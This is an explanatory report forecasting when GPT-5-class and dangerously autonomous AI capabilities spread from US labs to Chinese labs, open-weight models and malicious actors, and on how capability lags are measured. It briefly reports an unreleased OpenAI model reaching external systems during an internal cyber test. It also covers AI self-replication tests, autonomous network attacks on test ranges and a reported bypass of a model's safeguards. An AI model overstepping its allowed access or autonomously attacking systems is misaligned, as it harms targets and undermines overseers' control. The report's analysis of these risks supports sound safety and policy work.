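# When GPT-5-class and dangerous autonomous AI capabilities reach US labs, Chinese labs, open-weight models and malicious actors

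## What does a projection of AI capabilities by actor and date say?

A projection of AI capabilities by actor is a forecast of the date each group will obtain a given skill. US companies usually come first in such forecasts, then Chinese companies, then anyone able to run a downloaded model, and last the people who would use the skill to do harm. Governments and AI developers also care about the later dates, because a company can police how customers use a model on its own servers but nobody can police copies on private machines.

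Forecasters specify a capability either by comparison with an existing model or by what a model can do. A GPT-5-class model, for example, is at least as capable, on a stated measure, as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Dangerous autonomy is the second kind of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent becomes dangerously autonomous when its skill at something like cyberattack or copying itself to new machines passes a stated level above which it could do serious harm.

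### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Copying its weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who obtains them can have the system without paying to develop it.

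The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached, so it moves whenever a better model appears. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI by what models can do, with no fixed threshold for their size or training computation. A frontier model need not be on sale. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations.

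Mythos Preview is a closed model, which means outsiders can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests to the model. Controlling access lets the developer monitor use, ban accounts and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or recall it, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

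*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) prefers "open-weight" to the common term "open source" for most of these models, because their developers usually don't release the training data or training process. It also stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release.

### The four groups

US labs are the American companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They keep their strongest models closed. Chinese labs include DeepSeek and Z.AI, which have both published the weights of leading models.

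The third group, open-weight models, is defined by access. Its date is the day anyone can download a model with the given capability, whoever made it. One model can therefore set two dates, one for the lab that built it and one for open weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before offering it more widely, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A Chinese lab therefore had the capability before the public could download it.

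Malicious actors are the most mixed group. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunists, whose numbers grow as access gets cheaper and easier. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of open weights more finely:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round safeguards;
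- skilled developers, who can retrain a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it;
- well-resourced actors, with money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

Ordinary users do not need the skills of the other three, because they can download and run a model once a professional team has stripped its safeguards and posted the result.

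### The Longterm Wiki's table

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, has a table headed "Diffusion Timeline Estimates" that gives all four groups a date. Its two forward-looking rows are these:

| Capability | US labs | Chinese labs | Open source | Malicious actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 class | 2025 | 2026 | 2027–2028 | 2028–2030 |
| Dangerous autonomous agents | 2025–2026 | 2026–2027 | 2027–2028 | 2028–2029 |

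The "open source" column corresponds to open-weight models. The table also has rows for GPT-4-class models, named after the model OpenAI released in 2023, and for the o1/R1 class. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. R1 came from a Chinese lab and had downloadable weights, so it belongs to both the Chinese-lab and open-weight groups.

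The page describes its model's parameters as illustrative. The dates are projections from chosen inputs and are not evidence of what later happened.

### How such dates are calculated

Any table of this kind rests on one sum:

date for a group = first arrival + that group's lag

First arrival is the date any developer first reaches the threshold. The lag is the time from then until a given group reaches it. If a US lab is the first to cross a threshold, in March 2026, and open-weight models reach it nine months later, the date for open weights is December 2026.

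Forecasters seldom know the date of first arrival or the follower's lag exactly. If first arrival falls between January and June 2026 and the lag is six to twelve months, the follower will arrive between July 2026 and June 2027. Because the two uncertainties add up, the later columns of a projection should normally have wider ranges than the first.

Subtracting the US labs' dates from the other actors' dates gives the lags implied by the Longterm Wiki's table. For GPT-5-class models, the lag is one year for Chinese labs, two to three years for open weights and three to five years for malicious actors. For dangerous autonomous agents, the lags are one, two and three years, comparing the early ends of the date ranges with each other and the late ends with each other. In both rows, malicious actors are at least a year behind open weights.

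AI companies also make projections of this form. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models in the class of Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. This forecast is easy to confuse with the lag behind Mythos Preview, which is longer, at about eight to fourteen months, because it is counted from the model's public announcement on 7 April.

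The economic argument for expecting a lag, and for expecting it to end, is older than these examples. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, begin with the cost of training. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computation, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h over time and better algorithms raise f_a. A fixed level of performance therefore gets cheaper, which they call the access effect, while a fixed budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test: training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

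Pilz and colleagues then follow a single "Capability X" through three groups. The largest investors reach it first, companies with moderate budgets some time later, and individuals last. By then the largest investors have moved well beyond it. In this simple version, each group's spending stays constant, all groups get the same efficiency gains, and each group uses only models it has trained itself. They later relax all three conditions. Leaders who raise their spending or keep their algorithms secret pull further ahead. People who could never have paid for the training can get the capability through an API, stolen weights or openly released weights. The Longterm Wiki's column for open weights reflects the last of these routes.

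### Five assumptions

The dates in the table are meaningful only if each threshold stays fixed. "GPT-5 class" has to describe the same level of skill in 2030 as in 2025, even if frontier models are far more capable by then. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive each year, while matching a fixed capability gets cheaper. She writes that it is often only a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a high-end gaming chip. Misuse mostly depends on fixed capabilities, so a table about malicious actors needs fixed thresholds. But a threshold for danger is harder to keep fixed than one for skill. Tse and colleagues would set it partly by how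 well society can withstand an attack, so the same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable after defences improve.

Another assumption in the table is that US labs reach new capabilities first and the other groups follow in a fixed order. Pilz and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting US labs to be first, which is that whoever spends most on training tends to reach new capabilities before anyone else. This argument would apply equally to a Chinese company that outspent its American rivals. How far open-weight models trail Chinese labs, if at all, depends on whether those labs publish their weights as soon as they finish training or keep their best models closed.

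The fourth assumption is that lags stay stable. A forecaster who has seen one generation of models spread in a year expects the next to take about a year too. Higher spending by the leaders or secrecy about methods would lengthen the lag, while distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, would shorten it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs a more capable model to learn from, but can speed the spread of capabilities even from closed models.

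Finally, the table has malicious actors wait for open weights. Commey builds a model without that restriction. Each actor has several routes to an adequate substitute for a restricted model, including independent development, theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries and a rival's release. The actor's waiting time is the shortest of the waits along those routes:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …)

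If each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, the rates add. For example, an adversary who would wait two years on average for open weights has a rate of 0.5 a year. If the adversary also has an independent chance of stealing the model at the same rate, the combined rate is 1 a year and the expected wait falls to one year, even though neither route is faster. Opportunists have hardly any route besides open weights. Commey sets their rate near zero until release, and the table's assumption is close to exact for them.

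Commey allows for a further delay between the release of a model's weights and their effective use, and Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. This delay could explain the extra year or more that the Longterm Wiki's table puts between open-weight models and malicious actors.

### What the dates are for

Such a projection is mainly useful for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences, for instance by helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security or by building up disease monitoring. She says the buffer can start even before a capability first arrives, as soon as someone can clearly forecast it, so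 better forecasting starts the buffer earlier and slower release ends it later. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for cyber defenders who have access to the best closed systems. If the Longterm Wiki's table is taken at face value, defenders have about three years between the first dangerous autonomous agents and their use by malicious actors.

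Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave major technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to the Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations.

A head start helps only defenders who finish in time. In Commey's model, the chosen defenders must deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the model goes public. With constant rates, the probability that they do so is

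μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' rate of deployment, λ the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute and τ the length of the window in years. Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries, a modelling choice and not a measurement, is λ = 0.95, or an expected wait of about 1.05 years. If deployment takes six months on average, so that μ = 2, a one-year window succeeds about 64% of the time and a six-month window about 52%. Even with no public release at all the figure would be only 68%, because some adversaries would get there first by another route.

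## What counts as GPT-5-class or dangerously autonomous, and when did US labs get there?

The Longterm Wiki's table lists US labs as reaching GPT-5 class in 2025 and dangerous autonomous agents in 2025–2026. Checking either date requires deciding what a model must do to qualify. The choice of definition moves the GPT-5-class date by about four months at most, but the dangerous-autonomy date by more than a year.

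### GPT-5 as a yardstick

The research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests, or benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can be used to compare GPT-5 with other models. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the overlapping results of many models, and success on a hard one counts for more. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set it by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. On this measure, a GPT-5-class model is one that scores at least 150.

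This definition is still somewhat imprecise. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the score of 150 is for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and the model may score higher or lower at other settings. Epoch AI also recalculates all scores together when new results come in, so a model just under 150 could later reach it without being retrained or retested.

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses a different measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates how long a task would take them. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

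p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the estimate for the same model to 3 hours 34 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under two hours to eight. The new figure is 55% higher, which equals nearly three months of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2023. Anyone who compares a newer model's result on the current tasks with GPT-5's old result will therefore date the newer model's arrival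 at GPT-5's level too early. This mistake is easy to make because METR's FAQ still has the old figure.

In March 2026 METR also corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). GPT-5's horizon may therefore be slightly shorter than 3 hours 34 minutes.

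Single benchmarks give narrower comparisons. GPT-5 scored about 75% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform*. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored only 27% on a cybersecurity capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%.

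"GPT-5 class" is less precise than any of these measures because a model can improve much more on one than on another. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored almost three times as high as GPT-5 on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, but its time horizon on METR's original tasks was only a quarter longer. Another company's model could similarly match GPT-5 at programming but be far behind or far ahead of it at hacking.

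The word "class" also suggests some tolerance, but nobody has agreed how much. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the METR horizon. At that rate, a model three points below GPT-5 would have about two-thirds of its horizon. It would be too generous to include every model whose confidence interval overlaps GPT-5's, which would admit OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, with a horizon of about two hours. The two models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison between them is firmer than their separate intervals suggest.

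A usable definition of "GPT-5-class" requires a score at least equal to GPT-5's on one named measure. On METR's time-horizon measure, GPT-5 was the first model to qualify, as the previous best, xAI's Grok 4, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes on the original tasks. US labs therefore got there in August 2025, when GPT-5 was released, or in July if unreleased models count, because METR had access to it four weeks before release. The Longterm Wiki's "2025" is correct under all of these definitions.

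### Thresholds for danger

AI companies describe levels of capability that would call for stronger precautions, then judge whether each new model has reached them, rather than using a single model as the standard for dangerous autonomy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a High threshold and a higher Critical one. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs tighter security and, before release to outsiders, safeguards against misuse. The framework did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a Critical model.

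Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version set required protections for each level of capability, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite that introduced published safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. By July, four revisions had brought Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4. One of them changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so whether a model crosses it can depend on which version a forecaster uses.

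Models reached the biological thresholds earliest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, and first wrote feasible laboratory instructions late that year. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent High for biological capability in July 2025, a month before it released GPT-5.

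These biological results are evidence of danger more than autonomy, so their dates don't establish when US labs first had dangerous autonomous agents. A person still has to do the laboratory work, and AISI found that models struggled to do even the computer-based design of a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

Self-replication is closer to what people usually mean by dangerous autonomy. AISI tests simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Any date based on these tests depends on the pass mark. Models had passed a 50% mark by 2025 but were still short of near-certain success at the end of that year. The tests measure whether a model can do the steps when told to, which is what matters for misuse. Loss of control also depends on whether models try to replicate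 without being told to, and AISI had seen no evidence of that.

The threshold for AI research is the hardest to judge. In 2025 Anthropic divided it into two levels. A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it can dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, but added that ruling out that level with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

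The rewritten policy describes a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress, until Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the overall rate. The two doublings could happen years apart, because progress also depends on computing power, which does not double when researchers work twice as fast.

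A forecaster could also use METR's time horizon as a threshold, although it measures skill at technical tasks, not harm. Suppose the threshold is eight hours, roughly one working day. By METR's standard analysis, Opus 4.6 crossed it in February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. But some of METR's tasks are public, and without them the figure is 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores on them looked legitimate. If all tasks are included but the analysis adjusts for errors in estimating how long humans take, the figure is 7 hours 38 minutes. Under either alternative, the first model to pass eight hours is Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Opus 4.6. METR considers its choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices.

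### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI tests models' cyber skills with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task covers one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and the hardest, expert-level tasks usually need more than ten years' experience. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level narrow task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

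The result on the ranges was more striking, because Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the one called "The Last Ones". This range is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a user willing to pay for more tokens could probably have got further.

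OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the three completions soon afterwards. By mid-May, AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck could account for part of the rise from three to six. But no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, and the earlier version had got stuck partway. Versions of a model with the same name can therefore differ in skill even when they are only weeks apart.

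AISI counts the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both models beat that trend by a wide margin. The test set included six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt.

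The models scored so high on so few long tasks that it is impossible to say how far above the trend they were. METR had the same difficulty with an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Two companies made the jump at about the same time, which suggests it was not peculiar to one model, though AISI could not tell whether it was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

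AISI's ranges give the model a foothold inside the network, have no staff trying to stop the attack, and don't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also meets it if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

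In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as if each new model might reach High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. By August 2026 it had placed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models at High. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI described its tests as preliminary and did not confirm that Astra had reached Critical, but Astra is the first model for which it reported that it could not rule this out.

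The table brings together the main thresholds and the earliest date known for each.

| Area | Threshold | Earliest model identified | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Outscores PhD biologists on AISI's open-ended questions | Not named | Early 2024 |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI's High level | ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 |
| Self-replication | 60% success on AISI's simplified tests | Not named | 2025 |
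| Cyber | Completes an expert-level task set by AISI | Not named | April 2025 |
| Cyber | Completes a whole attack on an AISI range | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
| Cyber | OpenAI's Critical level | Astra, not ruled out | August 2026 |
| AI research | Anthropic's AI R&D-4 level | None; Opus 4.6 fell short | Not reached by February 2026 |

### Trained, used, shared and sold

Each date in the table also depends on what it means for a lab to "have" a model. After a company finishes training a model, it uses it internally, then gives it to selected outsiders, and months can pass before it sells the model to the public. The public seldom learns when training finished or internal use began, so the first date outsiders can observe is the latest date on which the lab could have reached a threshold.

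OpenAI was running and testing Astra by 7 August 2026, when it suspended any internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements. By November it was selling a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public. Counting only public models would have dated Astra's capabilities up to three months late.

An unreleased model can also do harm. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the model was not Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then halted research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and paused one type of training on its newest models for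 two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. For accidents of this kind, the relevant date is when a company starts using a model internally.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and put Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, on sale to everyone.

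Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers that described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is an interested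 party, but if its account is accurate, the government was reacting to safeguards that failed to block a capability many people already had.

The control ended after 18 days of negotiation. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

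Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to new models for testing, quickly sharing information about misuse, and setting aside computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

For this generation of models, then, "available" could mean 7 April, 9 June or 1 July. Even in July, the general public could buy Fable 5 but not use its full cyber skills, because its filters block requests that look like hacking and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead. The public could not get Fable 5 to do what Mythos Preview had done on AISI's range unless someone found a much more serious way round the safeguards.

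The episode may also make it harder to tell when US labs reach future capabilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Axios' *Global AI wars*, written while the control was in force, suggested that US companies might become reluctant to show their most capable models because they fear further intervention. If they do, new capabilities will appear in the public record later than US labs reached them, and the lag between US labs and everyone else will look shorter than it is.

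### One threshold, three dates

If the threshold is an AI agent that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, the date a model first reached it varies by 16 months depending on the test. A model first solved an expert-level task in April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first to complete a whole attack on a simulated network, in April 2026. The date for meeting OpenAI's Critical standard is August 2026 at the earliest, and that is provisional.

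The April 2026 date best fits the phrase "dangerous autonomous agents", because an expert-level task tests one skill in isolation and the Critical standard excludes agents that could already do serious damage to a poorly defended hospital or small business.

All three dates fall within the Longterm Wiki's range of 2025–2026 for US labs, so the first column of its table looks right under any of these definitions. The later columns depend more on the definition. The table implies that open-weight models reach this threshold two years after US labs, which would be April 2027, April 2028 or August 2028, counting from the three dates above.

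## How is the lag between one group of developers and another measured?

The Longterm Wiki's table puts Chinese labs one year behind US labs and open-weight models two or three years behind. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give shorter lags, mostly between two and ten months. These measurements differ partly because analysts use different tests and partly because they choose different start and end points for the lag.

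### Reading a lag off a chart

Most of these measurements share a basic procedure. The analyst plots the leading group's best score so far against time, which gives a line that rises in steps, one for each record-breaking release. The analyst then:

1. scores the follower's model on the same tests;
2. finds the first earlier model from the leading group with an equal or higher score;
3. subtracts that model's release date from the follower's.

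On the chart, the answer is the horizontal distance from the follower's point back to the leaders' line.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this procedure to compare open-weight models with closed models on sale to the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its standing lag had grown to 93 days.

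A model's lag at release is fixed, but the standing lag grows by a day every day until a better follower appears. Suppose each new follower arrives L months behind and the next one comes k months later. The standing lag then climbs from L to L + k before dropping back to L, and its average is L + k/2. With a lag of three months at release and two months between releases, the average standing lag is four months. Two analysts with the same data can therefore correctly report lags of three months and four months if they use different measures.

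The vertical distance on the chart shows how much better the leader is, but not how long the follower will need to match it. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the time, but the best Chinese one was about three months ahead of it, so the current lag for open weights as a group is the lag of Chinese models.

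### One score from many tests

The accuracy of a lag estimate depends on the benchmark scores behind it, and no single benchmark stays useful for long. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the approach behind Epoch AI's ECI, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Once every strong model scores close to 100%, a lagging developer appears to have caught up whether or not it has.

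Analysts get round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The index that Raschka uses is an estimate of this kind, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the simplest version:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it finds the values that best fit the models' results on the tasks.

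A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One unit more capability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If one model has a higher θ than another, its odds of solving a task are better by the same factor whether the task is easy or hard. CAISI reports θ on a scale like chess ratings, where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds.

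### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains, and gave each domain equal weight. These were the results for V4 Pro and two American models:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
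| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
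| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score, in points | | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. If 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, 460 points multiply them by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. CAISI later gave a more exact figure, a factor of ten for every 400 points, which raises the multiple to about 14. GPT-5.5 would then have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about a 60% chance of solving one that V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

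To estimate the lag from the score, CAISI combined these results with older ones, for a total of 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and looked for an American model at V4 Pro's level. It found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's technical report gave the company's own scores on benchmarks it had chosen. CAISI wrote that, judging by those scores, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek made a slightly weaker claim, saying that V4 Pro fell short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Horowitz in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

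The same model was therefore two months behind by DeepSeek's results and eight by CAISI's. Each organisation ran its own evaluations on a different set of benchmarks, and the table shows how much that choice can matter. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and level with it on one mathematics test. On the hacking, program-rewriting and puzzle benchmarks, V4 Pro was 33 to 39 points behind. An analyst who used only the mathematics tests would find almost no lag, because all three models score close to the maximum on them.

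A developer's results and CAISI's differed again two months later. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, which is older than both Claude models in Z.ai's comparison.

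### Public and private tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar tasks, without improving its general ability as much. PortBench is private, so developers cannot train on its tasks. CAISI also used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that tuning matters a great deal. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, rather than using a combined index. The lag at each threshold was the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, the lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten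 months on the eight private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards.

Besides tuning, two problems with private benchmarks may help explain the difference, since both would make the private lag look longer than it is. First, people who run private benchmarks often test Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, to keep their questions secret, and a poorly configured host can lower a model's score. Second, some of the benchmarks were less private for closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which may have helped its models cross thresholds early.

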